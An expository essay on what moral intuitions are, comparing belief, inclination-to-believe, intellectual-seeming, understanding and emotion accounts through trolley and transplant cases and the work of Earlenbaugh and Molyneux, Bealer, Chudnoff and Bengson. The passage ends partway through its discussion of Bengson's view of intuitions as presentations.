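# What moral intuitions are: seemings, beliefs, inclinations to believe or emotions

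## What is meant by a moral intuition

A moral intuition is, roughly, a person's response when a moral claim strikes them as true or false without their having reached that view by argument. Moral philosophers use such responses as evidence. If a theory permits an act that strikes almost everyone as plainly wrong, most philosophers count that against the theory. But they disagree about whether the response is an ordinary belief, an inclination to believe, a distinct experience in which the claim seems true, a product of understanding the claim, or an emotion.

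Four examples will prompt a moral intuition in most readers. One is the bare claim that torturing a sentient being for fun is wrong, which is among the opening examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intuition* (2012).

In *The Trolley Problem*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) describes a transplant surgeon whose five patients will die today without new organs. Two need a lung each, two need a kidney each, and the fifth needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type has just come in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks him for his organs, and he declines. Thomson reports that everybody she asked said it would be impermissible for the surgeon to cut him up anyway to save the five.

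Her article also contains the footbridge case. A runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and only a heavy weight in its path will stop it. You are standing on a footbridge over the track, next to a very large man who is leaning over the railing. A small shove would send him down in front of the trolley, which would kill him and save the five. Again everybody she asked said that the shove would be impermissible. (Her polling was informal; she gives no numbers.)

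The last example, which involves no people, is the claim that if one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. Logicians call such a relation transitive. Bedke's *Intuitionism in Ethics* lists this claim alongside the trolley cases as something that readers will find intuitively true.

The transplant case shows how philosophers use such responses to test moral theories. According to act utilitarianism, an act is right exactly when it produces the most well-being. Five lives outweigh one, so if the facts are as Thomson stipulates, the theory appears to require the operation. Anyone who starts from the thought that the operation is wrong has a reason to reject the theory, or at least to look for a mistake in the derivation.

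### Propositions, beliefs and dispositions

In these examples, a proposition strikes a person as true, such as the proposition that torture for fun is wrong. People can take different attitudes to the same proposition, such as believing, doubting or hoping it, and it is true or false regardless of who thinks it. Pust (2017) notes in *Intuitions, philosophical appeals to* that almost all philosophers agree that intuitions are mental states with propositional content. They disagree about which attitude to the proposition an intuition involves. The phrase "my intuition" can blur the distinction between attitude and proposition, because it can mean either my state of mind (the intuiting) or the claim that I find compelling (the intuited).

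To believe a proposition is to take it to be true. Most of a person's beliefs are standing beliefs, which they hold even when they aren't thinking about them, so someone asleep still believes that torture is wrong. An occurrent state is one that is happening now, like a pain or a passing thought. A disposition is a readiness to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. For example, a glass is fragile even before anyone drops it. Most people who have never heard of the footbridge case are already disposed to judge that pushing the man off the bridge is wrong. Whether they already have the intuition or acquire it only when they hear the case depends on which account of intuition is correct.

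A belief is non-inferential if the person does not base it on other beliefs. A detective's belief about the culprit, by contrast, is inferential because it is based on beliefs about footprints and alibis. Bengson, in *Intuition in Philosophical Inquiry*, points out that a non-inferential response may come only after long reflection, during which the person works out what the case involves. Bedke, following Robert Audi, also notes that a claim that needs no argument may still have one.

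### The role that identifies intuitions

Kauppinen's *A Humean Theory of Moral Intuition* (2013) identifies moral intuitions by the role they are supposed to play in justification, because defining them as beliefs or as seemings would assume an answer to the dispute over what they are. The paper begins with a passage from Hume about a man who exercises because he wants to stay healthy. He wants health so that he can work, work so that he can earn money, and money because it brings pleasure, but he has no further reason for wanting pleasure. Moral justification also stops somewhere, and Kauppinen counts as intuitions the responses that people treat as legitimate stopping places.

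Kauppinen's definition has a stronger and a weaker form. In the stronger form, having the intuition that a proposition p is true gives someone some justification for believing p, without their having to infer it from anything else. This justification is defeasible, meaning other considerations can cancel it. In the weaker form, the person may treat p as an initially credible starting point in the search for reflective equilibrium, the process of adjusting principles and particular judgments until they fit together. Both forms cover only philosophically relevant, non-empirical beliefs, roughly those that bear on whether to accept a philosophical view and that standard scientific inquiry could not establish. Kauppinen says that intuitions play either role "putatively", so a sceptic who thinks no response deserves such trust can still use the definition.

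Thomson, for example, takes it as "a datum" that toppling a man off a footbridge infringes one of his rights. In her view, a theorist of rights has to explain why this is so but does not have to establish that it is.

More than one kind of mental state might play this role. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on intuition assumes that philosophical intuitions form a single psychological kind, but acknowledges that some philosophers doubt it. Kauppinen allows for more than one kind. He calls the responses to torture and the footbridge substantive, because they concern which acts are wrong. He calls the response to the transitivity claim formal, because even a nihilist, who thinks that nothing is better than anything else, could accept the claim. An account of moral intuitions might therefore be right about substantive ones, such as the response to the surgeon case, and wrong about formal ones.

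Bengson goes beyond the role these responses play and lists ten observations that any theory of them should explain. He observes, for example, that the responses are conscious, that they involve no conscious step from premises, that a person can have one and still withhold judgment, and that they sometimes conflict with what the person previously thought. Most of this is widely accepted, except the claim that the responses are conscious. A philosopher who identifies intuitions with dispositions has to say that people have them even while thinking about something else.

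### Hunches, expertise and considered judgments

People also call many other things intuitions. A parent has an "intuition" that their child is innocent of a crime. An experienced nurse sees at once that a newborn has sepsis, and firefighters and chess players make similarly fast and often excellent judgments without weighing up the options. Some psychologists use the word even more broadly, for almost any quick, automatic response. Kauppinen's role excludes the nurse's judgment, however good it is, because a laboratory can check whether the baby has sepsis, while no such test exists for whether the surgeon may operate.

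Hunches and guesses differ from intuitions. Bealer (1998), in *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy*, imagines asking you which of his hands holds a coin. You may have a hunch that it is the left, but it does not seem to you that it is, and the hunch disappears as soon as he shows you the coin in his right hand. Bealer explains the difference by saying that a hunch is not a seeming, but this already assumes his own view that intuitions are seemings. A more neutral explanation is that hunches do not play the role of intuitions, because people do not ordinarily offer a mere hunch, about coins or about ethics, as a starting point that others should take seriously.

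According to Bedke, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick warned that people confuse intuitions with the conclusions of rapid, half-conscious reasoning and with current opinions that look self-evident only because they are familiar. A person could make either mistake sincerely, which limits how much anyone can conclude from a report that some claim "just seems" true.

Intuitions also differ from considered judgments, though philosophers often conflate the two. W. D. Ross wrote in 1930 that "the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people are the data of ethics", a remark that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* treats as the key to his method. Ross compared these convictions to the sense-perceptions that are the data of natural science. Such convictions sound like settled beliefs. John Rawls later tried to specify which moral judgments should count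 as data.

Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, required seven things of a considered judgment. The judge must be safe from the consequences of the decision and must not stand to gain by it. The case must involve an actual conflict of interests, and the judge must first inquire into the facts and hear all sides. The judge must feel certain. Competent judges must agree, by and large, on similar cases. Finally, the judgment must be "intuitive", meaning that the judge does not reach it by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles. If the judge did, Rawls argued, testing those principles against the judgment would be circular. He did not use "intuitive" to mean impulsive or instinctive.

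The third requirement rules out hypothetical cases, so verdicts on the surgeon and the footbridge would not qualify. Rawls's better-known definition of 1971 is looser. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* summarises it, a considered judgment is one a person makes with confidence and with the ability, opportunity and desire to decide correctly. The person is, for example, well enough informed, not frightened or upset, and has nothing to gain. A judgment that meets these conditions can still be the conclusion of an argument, and someone who is frightened or partial can still have an intuition.

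Rawls also said in 1951 that his method did not depend on what caused considered judgments, which might be emotion or insight into special moral properties. Moral theory can therefore make some progress without settling what intuitions are, but the question matters when someone asks why intuitions should be trusted as data. Bedke observes that philosophers who take intuitions to be seemings give seemings the role that Ross gave to convictions.

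### Five accounts and what follows from each

On the doxastic account, an intuition is a belief or judgment. David Lewis called intuitions "simply opinions". Narrower versions of the account limit intuitions to occurrent beliefs that a person forms without conscious inference.

On the inclination account, a moral intuition is a tendency to believe a proposition, though the person may resist it. Peter van Inwagen suggests that some intuitions are of this kind, and Ernest Sosa adds that the tendency must come merely from understanding the proposition.

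Bealer and Michael Huemer hold that an intuition is an intellectual seeming. This is a conscious state, distinct from belief, in which a proposition seems true when one thinks about it. The usual comparison is with a stick in water, which still looks bent to people who know it is straight.

The understanding account comes from Ross, and Audi is its main living defender. It holds that some moral propositions are self-evident, meaning they are true and a person has justification for believing them just by understanding them adequately. Intuitions, on this account, are the product of such understanding. Since this is a claim about where intuitions come from, it is compatible with taking them to be either beliefs or seemings.

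Sentimentalists hold that moral intuitions are emotions or consist of emotional responses. Kauppinen defends this view for substantive intuitions, arguing that a person who feels indignation at an act thereby experiences it as wrong. Sabine Roeser holds a related view, that the emotion itself contains a judgment.

| Account | Can one have the intuition without the belief? | Must it be conscious? | Must it have a feeling? | Must it come from understanding? | Does it motivate? |
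|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | No | Only on versions that require an occurrent belief | No | Only on versions that require grasp of the concepts alone | Only if moral beliefs do |
| Inclination to believe | Yes | Not on the plain version; some require a conscious inclination | No | Only on Sosa's version | Nothing follows |
| Intellectual seeming | Yes | Yes | Yes, the felt character of seeming true; no emotion | No | Not by itself, if purely cognitive states cannot move people |
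| Product of understanding | Only if the product is not a belief | Depends on the product | Depends on the product | Yes | Nothing follows |
| Emotion | Yes for Kauppinen; no for Roeser | Yes | Yes, though it may be faint | No | Yes |

People's answers to the four examples don't show which row is correct. Someone who says that the surgeon must not operate could be stating a belief, following an inclination to believe, reporting how things seem or expressing indignation, and the answer would be "no" on every account.

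Cases where intuition and belief conflict are stronger evidence. Bedke finds it plausible that many act consequentialists, who judge acts by their results alone, still have the intuition that the transplant is wrong even though they believe it is permissible. If he is right, the simple belief account is false, but three or four rivals remain. How people talk about intuition and what they notice through introspection are evidence about whether an intuition must be conscious and whether it has a feeling. Bealer reports a distinct episode of seeming, while Timothy Williamson says he finds nothing in himself beyond a conscious inclination to believe.

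Experiments that alter people's emotions, and studies of patients with impaired emotional responses, are better evidence that emotion influences moral verdicts than that intuitions are emotions, since an emotion might cause an intuition without being one. Motivation might also test the sentimentalist account, for instance when people act on how a case strikes them and against what they believe, but only if a mere seeming could not have moved them. Whether intuitions must come from understanding is largely a matter for argument, because it depends on whether someone could fully understand a moral claim, reflect on it and still reject it.

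Surveys and the moral judgments that AI developers collect come last because they record verdicts, meaning the answers people give, whatever state of mind lies behind them. Bedke points out that it is unclear how far self-reports in experiments reflect intuitions and how far they reflect beliefs. A single question about whether the surgeon may operate cannot separate the two, but a questionnaire could begin to do so by asking the consequentialist both how the transplant strikes them and what they believe about it.

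## How people talk and reason: intuitions as beliefs or inclinations to believe

Beliefs and inclinations to believe are familiar states of mind. If moral intuitions are one or the other, philosophers need no new kind of mental state to explain why the surgeon's operation strikes people as wrong. Much of the evidence for and against this view concerns which reports of intuitions make sense, which contradict themselves, and what people can infer from them.

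### Intuitions as beliefs

Lewis held that intuitions and philosophical theories are both opinions. Some are general and some particular, and people hold some more firmly than others. On this view, a utilitarian who hears of the transplant case and judges the operation wrong has two conflicting opinions, a general one about what makes acts right and a particular one about this operation, and must give up at least one of them.

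This fits how thought experiments usually proceed. Nimtz (2010), in *Saving the Doxastic Account of Intuitions*, discusses Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Jackson asks whether she will learn anything when she leaves. A reader who decides that she will has formed a belief because of the story, and will probably retell the story if anyone challenges that belief. Nimtz finds it natural to identify the intuition with the belief. The transplant case works the same way.

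Beliefs can also be either occurrent or standing, and the same appears to be true of intuitions. The reader has a thought about Mary while reading, but we would ordinarily say that they still have the intuition a week later. Nimtz also cannot find any feeling that distinguishes intuitions from other thoughts. A philosopher may feel a sense of insight on first meeting a famous case and only boredom the hundredth time, although the intuition is the same.

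The account is too broad as it stands. People believe that they are hungry, or that some theorem is true because a textbook says so, and these beliefs are not intuitions. The usual remedy is to count only beliefs that arise in a certain way. De Cruz's *Where Philosophical Intuitions Come From* quotes the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who define intuitive judgments as judgments that do not rest on explicit reasoning the person can consciously observe. Hilary Kornblith and Michael Devitt hold similar views. Linguistics offers a precedent, as Stich and Tobia explain in *Intuition and Its Critics*. Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition ask speakers whether a sentence is grammatical, and call the answer that comes to mind almost at once an intuition.

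But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this definition is still too broad. Someone who sees that the kettle is boiling, or remembers what they had for breakfast, also forms a belief without conscious inference. In ethics, requiring the belief to have moral content would exclude these cases, but it would still let in remembered moral conclusions. Suppose someone concluded years ago, after a long argument, that eating meat is wrong, and has since forgotten the argument. Asked about it today, they answer at once that it is wrong, without inferring this from anything.

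On Kirk Ludwig's stricter version, a belief is an intuition only if it comes solely from competence with the concepts involved. This excludes the kettle and forgotten-argument cases, but it also creates problems. If competence guarantees truth, intuitions can never be mistaken, and when two people disagree about the surgeon, at most one of them is having an intuition. People would also find it hard to know by introspection that they were having one, since they cannot observe the unconscious causes of their beliefs.

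Another argument for the belief account, specific to ethics, is that beliefs may serve moral philosophers' purposes better than mere seemings do. One purpose is to test theories. Someone who tells a utilitarian "I believe that the operation is wrong" has taken a position and needs to defend it, whereas someone who says "it seems wrong to me, though I don't believe that it is" gives the utilitarian little to worry about. Particularists, who think that moral knowledge begins with verdicts on particular cases instead of general principles, also rely on those verdicts more heavily than they could easily rely on mere seemings. Intuitions are also supposed to end the regress of reasons, and a seeming may be poorly suited to this because one can still ask why anyone should trust how things seem.

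This argument shows that moral inquiry needs beliefs, but not that those beliefs are the intuitions. A philosopher who takes intuitions to be seemings can agree that a seeming counts for little until the person endorses it. The philosopher can then say that we test the theory against the resulting belief, and that the seeming explains why the person holds it. Beliefs also don't obviously end the regress any better than seemings do, since one can ask why anyone should trust a belief held without argument.

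### The conjunction test

A more direct way to test whether a state is a kind of belief is to see whether a person can coherently claim to be in it while denying the belief. Joshua Earlenbaugh and Bernard Molyneux use this "conjunction test" in *Intuitions Are Inclinations to Believe* (2009). They begin with states that plainly involve belief. "I am glad that it's raining, but I don't believe that it's raining" contradicts itself, and so do the corresponding sentences with "I regret", "I realise" and "I judge". By contrast, "I hope that it's raining, but I don't believe that it is" makes sense, as do the corresponding sentences about wishing and doubting.

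A person can coherently say "I find it intuitive that P, but I do not believe it", just as they can hope that P without believing it. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux point out that physicists can truly say this of the premises of classical mechanics. A consequentialist can say it of the claim that the surgeon must not operate. Since "I judge that P, but I don't believe that P" is a contradiction, the test counts against calling intuitions either judgments or beliefs.

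Earlenbaugh and Molyneux then consider whether an intuition might involve something weaker than belief, by looking at how people reason. Someone who is sad that it is raining, and who knows that rain calls for an umbrella, can conclude that they need one, but someone who merely hopes that it is raining cannot. Being sad that it is raining involves believing that it is, and this belief supplies the missing premise. Suspicion is an intermediate case. A person can suspect that it is raining without quite believing it, but they must give the idea some credence, so a suspicion can still support taking the umbrella. They call such states credence-entailing.

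Earlenbaugh and Molyneux think intuitions fail this weaker test too, because "I find it intuitive that P even though I place no credence in it" is also coherent. Their example is a principle of set theory that Bertrand Russell showed to be contradictory. If they are right, having an intuition does not by itself give a person a premise to reason from. The claim that the transplant is wrong can refute act utilitarianism only for someone who gives that claim at least some credence. Those who favour the belief account for its usefulness in testing theories make much the same observation, but they infer that intuitions must be beliefs, because only beliefs could be used to test theories. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux infer instead that something other than the intuition is used.

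The way people ordinarily talk about error fits their result. A person can be misled by an intuition or refuse to be misled by it, but a false belief does not mislead the person who holds it, because that person has already been misled.

Some of the sentences that sound contradictory in this test may not be. "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true, and perhaps "I judge that P, but I don't believe it" is absurd for the same reason. This doesn't affect the result for intuition, which rests on a sentence that sounds fine. A more serious difficulty is that people can be wrong about what they believe. A manager may sincerely deny believing that women make worse engineers, but treat every female applicant as if they did. A defender of the belief account could say that the consequentialist who disowns the intuition about the surgeon still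 half believes it. But this needs independent support from the consequentialist's behaviour, and without that support the test remains a serious problem for the belief account.

### From belief to inclination

Van Inwagen wrote in 1997 that an intuition that is not a belief may be a tendency that moves us towards one "without taking us all the way to acceptance". Nimtz turns this into a mixed account, on which some intuitions are beliefs and others are only inclinations to believe. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux hold that all intuitions are inclinations to believe.

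On the simplest version, to have an intuition is to be disposed to believe something. This is too broad, like the simplest belief account. I may be disposed to believe that there is a dog behind me, since I would believe it if I turned round. I may also be disposed to believe a difficult theorem, since I would believe it if I worked through the proof. Neither disposition is an intuition. In 1998, Sosa required that the disposition come from understanding alone. This rules out the dog example, because I can't find out whether a dog is there through understanding alone.

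Sosa later described an intuition as an attraction to assent that a person feels just from considering a proposition. This attraction is a conscious episode, and it is not obvious how it differs from a seeming. Nimtz notes that Sosa had already suggested in 1998 that seemings might themselves be inclinations to believe, some based on sensory experience and others on understanding.

Williamson takes a less restrictive view. He thinks philosophers' intuitions are judgments, or inclinations to judge, that come from capacities people use all the time. Someone who can tell whether a real surgeon has wronged a patient can use the same ability to judge an imaginary case. On his view, there is no special faculty of intuition, and intuitions need not all have the same source.

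### Three opposites

The conjunction test rules out belief but leaves several other candidates, because "it seems to me that P, but I don't believe it" is just as coherent. To show that intuitions are specifically inclinations to believe, Earlenbaugh and Molyneux consider the ways a person can fail to find something intuitive.

Let P be the claim that it is wrong to break a promise to someone who has died, and suppose that John finds P intuitive. This report has three different opposites. John might not find P intuitive, perhaps because he has never thought about it. He might find P *not* intuitive, in which case he has considered it and reacted negatively. Or he might find it intuitive that P is false, so that breaking such a promise seems permissible to him. The second report, unlike the first, requires John to have some attitude to P. It differs from the third because John might find neither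 P nor its denial intuitive.

Suppose an intuition is a two-place attitude, meaning a simple relation between a person and a proposition. This relation can hold between John and P, fail to hold, or hold between John and the denial of P. None of these matches the second opposite. An inclination to believe has more parts, so a "not" can go in more places.

| Report | Simple two-place attitude | Inclination to believe |
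|---|---|---|
| John does not find P intuitive | John does not have the intuition that P | John has no inclination to believe P |
| John finds P not intuitive | No equivalent | John has an inclination not to believe P |
| John finds not-P intuitive | John has the intuition that not-P | John has an inclination to believe not-P |

One could fill the gap by adding a second attitude, an "anti-intuition". Earlenbaugh and Molyneux answer that this would leave too much unexplained, including the tension in finding the same claim both intuitive and not intuitive. If intuition and anti-intuition are separate attitudes, we need an extra law stating that they conflict, and that law only restates what needed explaining. If John is instead inclined to believe P and also inclined not to, the tension is easy to understand, because he cannot do both. Their account also explains why someone who finds not-P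 intuitive will usually find P not intuitive, since a rational person inclined to believe one of two contradictory claims will be inclined not to believe the other.

The argument creates a difficulty for anyone who treats intuition as a bare two-place relation. But a defender of seemings can hold, as Ole Koksvik does, that seemings are positive or negative, so that a claim can seem true or seem false. The second opposite then describes a claim that seems false to John. Nor does the defender need a special law to explain the tension, because a claim cannot be both true and false, so one of two opposed seemings must be mistaken.

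This reply must account for people who find P not intuitive because they are inclined to reserve judgment, since P need not seem false to them. The defender of seemings can say that they have considered P without its seeming either true or false. It must also be possible for P to seem false before its denial seems true, or the second and third opposites will be the same. That is plausible when the denial is complicated or the person has not yet thought about it, but less so for a claim as simple as John's.

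Earlenbaugh and Molyneux insist that their point concerns distinct states of affairs and does not depend on where English allows a "not". They are right that the three reports describe different situations. An account of intuition must therefore have enough structure to describe all three, but inclinations are only one way to supply that structure.

### Inclinations that lose

The conjunction test can also be applied to the inclination account. "I have an intuition that P, but I am not inclined to believe it" sounds coherent, and many consequentialists might say it about the surgeon. If intuitions were inclinations to believe, that sentence should be a contradiction.

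Earlenbaugh and Molyneux reply by distinguishing competing inclinations from net ones. A dieter may be inclined to eat a slice of cake and also inclined to leave it. The net inclination is the stronger of the two. Likewise, a consequentialist can be inclined to believe that the transplant is wrong, but the arguments for consequentialism produce a stronger inclination to believe that it is permissible. When such a person denies being inclined to believe the intuition, they mean that they have no net inclination to believe it.

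An opponent may insist that someone could have the intuition without even a competing inclination to believe it. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux ask the reader to imagine finding a claim intuitive, having no inclination to resist it, and still having no inclination to believe it. They think there are no such cases. Yet people do have intuitions that they are not inclined to resist, and on many matters they have no inclination either way. They argue that such cases are therefore most likely impossible because no one can have an intuition without some inclination to believe it.

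This is an inference to the best explanation, but there is a rival explanation. Those who take intuitions to be seemings usually say that a seeming gives rise to an inclination to believe. If it always does so when nothing interferes, then everyone who finds a claim intuitive and feels no resistance to it will be inclined to believe it. We would therefore expect no exceptions whether the intuition is the inclination or its cause.

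The inclination account has an attractive explanation of how intuitions lead to beliefs. An inclination to go to bed leads to going to bed unless something prevents it. In the same way, an inclination to believe P leads to believing P and not some other claim. In a second paper of the same year, *If Intuitions Must Be Evidential then Philosophy is in Big Trouble*, Earlenbaugh and Molyneux imagine a philosopher, Harry, who is strongly inclined to believe four propositions but has no idea why. He cannot argue for them from more appealing premises, but his colleagues share the inclinations, so he makes a career of refuting theories that conflict with them. Harry's inclinations look very much like intuitions.

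However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some views of dispositions imply that being disposed to believe something cannot explain why one believes it. Saying that opium puts people to sleep because it tends to do so doesn't identify the cause, and saying "I believe it because I am inclined to" may not either. A seeming, by contrast, would be a further fact about the person that could explain the inclination.

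### Intuitions in a sleeping philosopher

George Bealer objects that people have far more inclinations to believe than intuitions. As he writes, he says, he is spontaneously inclined to believe countless things about numbers, but he has no intuitions about them because his mind is occupied with writing. An intuition requires something further to happen. On this view, a driver in heavy traffic has no intuition about the footbridge case until the question comes up, even if they are already inclined to condemn the shove.

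Earlenbaugh and Molyneux deny that intuitions have to be conscious episodes. Their example is Edmund Gettier, who became famous for cases in which a person has a justified true belief without knowledge. One can truly say that Gettier intuits this about his cases even when he is asleep. They say that people who suppose intuitions are always conscious commit the refrigerator-light fallacy, like someone who concludes that the light is always on because it is on whenever they look. English offers some further support, since we say that someone was thinking or feeling something yesterday at noon, but it is odd to say that they were *intuiting* that torture is wrong.

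But this way of talking cannot settle what intuitions are. A sleeping man can be afraid of spiders because he would feel afraid if he saw one, and this does not show that there are no episodes of fear. According to Nimtz, Joel Pust holds that "intuition" refers primarily to a conscious episode, but that in a secondary sense we apply the word to people who are not currently having one. On the natural reading of this secondary sense, Gettier has the intuition in his sleep because he would have the episode if he considered the case.

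Bealer also describes an inclination with the wrong sort of origin. A surgeon could presumably alter someone's brain so that they felt spontaneously inclined to believe that gold has atomic number 79. This inclination would not be an intuition, since gold's atomic number is a matter for chemistry. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux reply that they regard intuitions as only one kind of inclination to believe. They are not sure what distinguishes this kind, but suggest it may be that people cannot tell where their intuitions come from, whereas someone who is inclined to believe in a pleasant afterlife may know that the idea is comforting. But this suggestion does not exclude the patient's inclination, because the patient might not know where it came from either. Sosa's requirement of understanding does exclude that inclination, though it commits the inclination account to a particular view of where intuitions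 come from.

### Mountains and the word "counterintuitive"

Some metaphysicians hold views which entail that there are no mountains, and other philosophers call these views highly counterintuitive. People know that there are mountains by seeing them or hearing about them, so on accounts that limit intuitions to a special intellectual seeming, nobody intuits that mountains exist. Yet denying that they exist is a standard example of a counterintuitive claim. Williamson concludes from this that philosophers apply the vocabulary of intuition to quite ordinary judgments and inclinations.

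The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers two replies. The claim people find counterintuitive may be that no arrangement of matter, however large and rocky, would be enough to make a mountain, and a person could reject that claim by intellectual seeming alone. Or "counterintuitive" may just mean here that the view contradicts something for which we have extremely good grounds. Nimtz sets mountains aside for a different reason. A theory of intuition should address the puzzle of how anyone knows whether Mary learns something, and there is no such puzzle about how we know that Switzerland has mountains.

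Moral examples can mix intuition with perception or testimony in the same way. A theory on which Roman slave-owners did nothing wrong is counterintuitive, but no one knows by intuition that Rome had slave-owners. The first rejoinder works well here, since the intuition is that it is wrong to own and treat people in that way, and we know from history that Romans did so. Calling a theory counterintuitive is therefore weak evidence that the intuition itself draws on ordinary knowledge of the world.

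### What philosophers say when asked

Kuntz and Kuntz (2011), in *Surveying Philosophers About Philosophical Intuition*, asked 282 philosophers from several regions of the world, with varied academic backgrounds and specialisms, what intuitions are. The respondents did not agree on a single account, but they did distinguish between using intuitions to come up with theories and using them to test theories. J. R. Kuntz's doctoral thesis, *Methods and approaches to theories of philosophical intuitions* (2012), reports that professional philosophers were more inclined to give intuitions a role in discovery than in justification.

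That preference would fit Earlenbaugh and Molyneux's view that intuitions start inquiries and make premises persuasive without serving as evidence. But a person can think that intuitions are especially useful for discovery and also accept them as evidence. Andow (2021) cites the survey to support the observation that many philosophers believe intuitions have an evidential role.

Even a unanimous answer would mainly have shown how philosophers use the word "intuition". Usage helps show whether intuitions are beliefs, because people can sensibly say they have an intuition that something is true but don't believe it. It is much less helpful in deciding whether intuitions are conscious inclinations to believe or seemings, since a person in either state will say that the operation strikes them as wrong. To find a difference between the two, philosophers have had to look at the experience itself.

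## What introspection reports: intuitions as a distinct kind of seeming

One of De Morgan's laws in logic is that "not (A or B)" is equivalent to "not A and not B". Bealer observes, in a passage that Bengson quotes in *The Intellectual Given* (2015), that people who first consider such a law often have no sense of whether it is true, but after a moment's reflection it seems obvious. Bealer calls this event a seeming. He means a conscious episode, not a hedge as in "it seems to be raining, but I'm not sure", and he holds that to have an intuition is to have such an episode.

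Moral claims can come to seem true in the same way. Someone who wonders whether it is possible to wrong the dead may at first find that neither answer seems true. Then they think of a promise made to a dying friend, and it seems to them that breaking it would be wrong. On Bealer's view, this seeming is the intuition.

Huemer defines an intuition that p more exactly, as a state in which p seems true to a person from thinking about p, without depending on inference from other beliefs. The definition excludes seeing that the kettle is boiling, remembering an old conclusion about eating meat, and working out who committed a crime.

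Neither Bealer nor Huemer explains in much detail what a seeming is. Bealer treats it as a basic kind of state that no one can analyse in other terms. Huemer has said that appearances represent their contents as actually being so, and that they have a certain force. Bengson objects that beliefs also represent their contents as actually being so, since anyone who believes that torture is wrong takes it to be actually wrong. Unless defenders of seemings can say more, a sceptic may suspect that "seeming" is a new name for a belief or an inclination to believe.

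Around 2010, Chudnoff, Bengson and Koksvik each tried to describe intuitions in more detail. Koksvik (2017), in *The phenomenology of intuition*, traces this work to James Pryor's suggestion that perceptual experiences justify beliefs because of how they feel. All three hope that intuitions justify beliefs in a similar way, but their descriptions of intuitions could be right even if intuitions don't.

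### A feel that all intuitions have in common

Seeing a red ball feels different from seeing a green one because the experiences have different contents, but both have a visual character that hearing a bell lacks. Koksvik argues that if intuitions have a characteristic feel, it must be like this visual character and not depend on what the intuition is about. The same feel must be present when it seems that torturing someone for fun is wrong and when it seems that anything red is coloured. Horror at the thought of torture doesn't qualify, because people don't feel horror when it seems to them that anything red is coloured.

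Defenders of seemings usually try to convey this feel by contrasting two ways of accepting the same claim. Chudnoff (2019), in *In Search of Intuition*, uses the claim that every non-empty set of natural numbers has a smallest member. A reader can derive it from the principle of mathematical induction, or can think of such a set as a selection from the number line and notice that, whatever the selection, one number has to be furthest to the left. Both ways lead to belief, but Chudnoff says that the claim feels true because of the reasons for it in the first case and on its own merits in the second. He defines intuitions by this second feel, not by their speed or origin, so an intuition can take deliberate effort.

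Similarly, accepting that a practice is unjust because a trusted friend says so is different from having it strike you as unjust. Defenders of the belief account can accept this difference, because most versions of the account already deny that beliefs with the wrong origin, such as a friend's testimony, count as intuitions.

Chudnoff (2011), in *What Intuitions Are Like*, argues that no restriction on origins will be enough. He borrows John Foster's case of a blindfolded clairvoyant who can learn that the wall in front of him is red just by directing his attention forwards, without inferring it or being told. The clairvoyant gets the same information as someone who sees the wall, and gets it just as directly, but he lacks the impression that a red wall is before him. Chudnoff thinks that a belief about an abstract matter could lack the corresponding impression in the same way, however it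 arose. The argument works only if intuitions do have such an impression, which Williamson and others deny.

### Three descriptions of one intuition

Suppose a reader considers the claim that torturing someone for fun is wrong, and the claim seems true. Chudnoff, Bengson and Koksvik agree that the reader is in a conscious state distinct from belief, but they each describe that state differently.

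Chudnoff begins with perception. When you look at your car and seem to see that it is red, you also seem to see its redness, which makes it true that the car is red. When you look at the speedometer, you may seem to see that the car is doing 60 miles an hour, but you do not seem to see what makes this true, only a dial that indicates it. Chudnoff says that an experience has presentational phenomenology with respect to a claim when the claim seems true and you also seem to be aware of something that makes it true, as when you see the car's colour but not when you read its speed off the dial.

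According to Chudnoff, the awareness in an intuition is intellectual. In his example, Albert wonders whether every diameter of a circle is a line of symmetry. Albert pictures a circle, imagines folding it along several diameters and thinks about what a diameter is. Suddenly his thoughts fit together, and the claim seems true in a way that seems to be grounded in his awareness of what circles and diameters are.

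On this account, someone who intuits that torture for fun is wrong must seem to themselves to be aware of something that makes it wrong, such as the victim's agony or the torturer's treating that agony as entertainment. Some readers will recognise this description, but in a later chapter Bengson objects that many ordinary moral intuitions do not fit it. It seems obvious that it is wrong to slaughter people for recreation and right to protect your children from lethal danger, yet people often feel that they don't know what makes these claims true.

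Chudnoff anticipates this worry, using the example of an intuition that, other things being equal, one ought not to lie. A person may be only obscurely aware of what makes this true, like someone who seems to spot a friend across a dark, smoky club. Vivid mental images may draw attention away from the awareness. Or the awareness may concern another claim within the same experience, just as someone who looks at a speedometer sees what makes it true that the dial reads 60, but not what makes it true that the car is going 60.

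These replies protect the account but make it hard to test, because Chudnoff can tell anyone who reports no such awareness that theirs was obscure. He also concedes in his later book, as Bengson notes in a 2014 review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that his conditions exclude many cases in which a particular action seems right or wrong. This exclusion matters far more in ethics than for a theory of mathematical intuition, because responses to particular actions, such as the surgeon's operation and the shove from the footbridge, are among the main examples of moral intuitions.

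Bengson does not require any awareness of what makes the claim true. He sorts mental states with content into three groups. Some, such as hopes, do not represent the world as being any particular way. Beliefs represent it as being a certain way but only endorse a claim. Perceptual experiences, which Bengson calls presentations, represent the world as being a certain way and also *present* the claim as being so. He distinguishes the last two groups by contrasting being under the impression that something is so with having the impression that it is. Someone who has read that people in India commonly eat with the right hand is under the impression that they do, but nothing now gives them that impression.

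A presentation need not involve rich sensations. If you hold your hand behind your back with the thumb above the forefinger, you have the impression that your thumb is on top, though you can't see it and may notice no particular sensation. Bengson thinks intuitions are presentations too. He lists several features of presentations, which the torture example illustrates. The reader doesn't base the impression that torture is wrong on other mental states, and doesn't choose to have it. The impression can be more or less clear. It inclines the reader to believe that torture is wrong, and makes that belief seem fitting to the reader.

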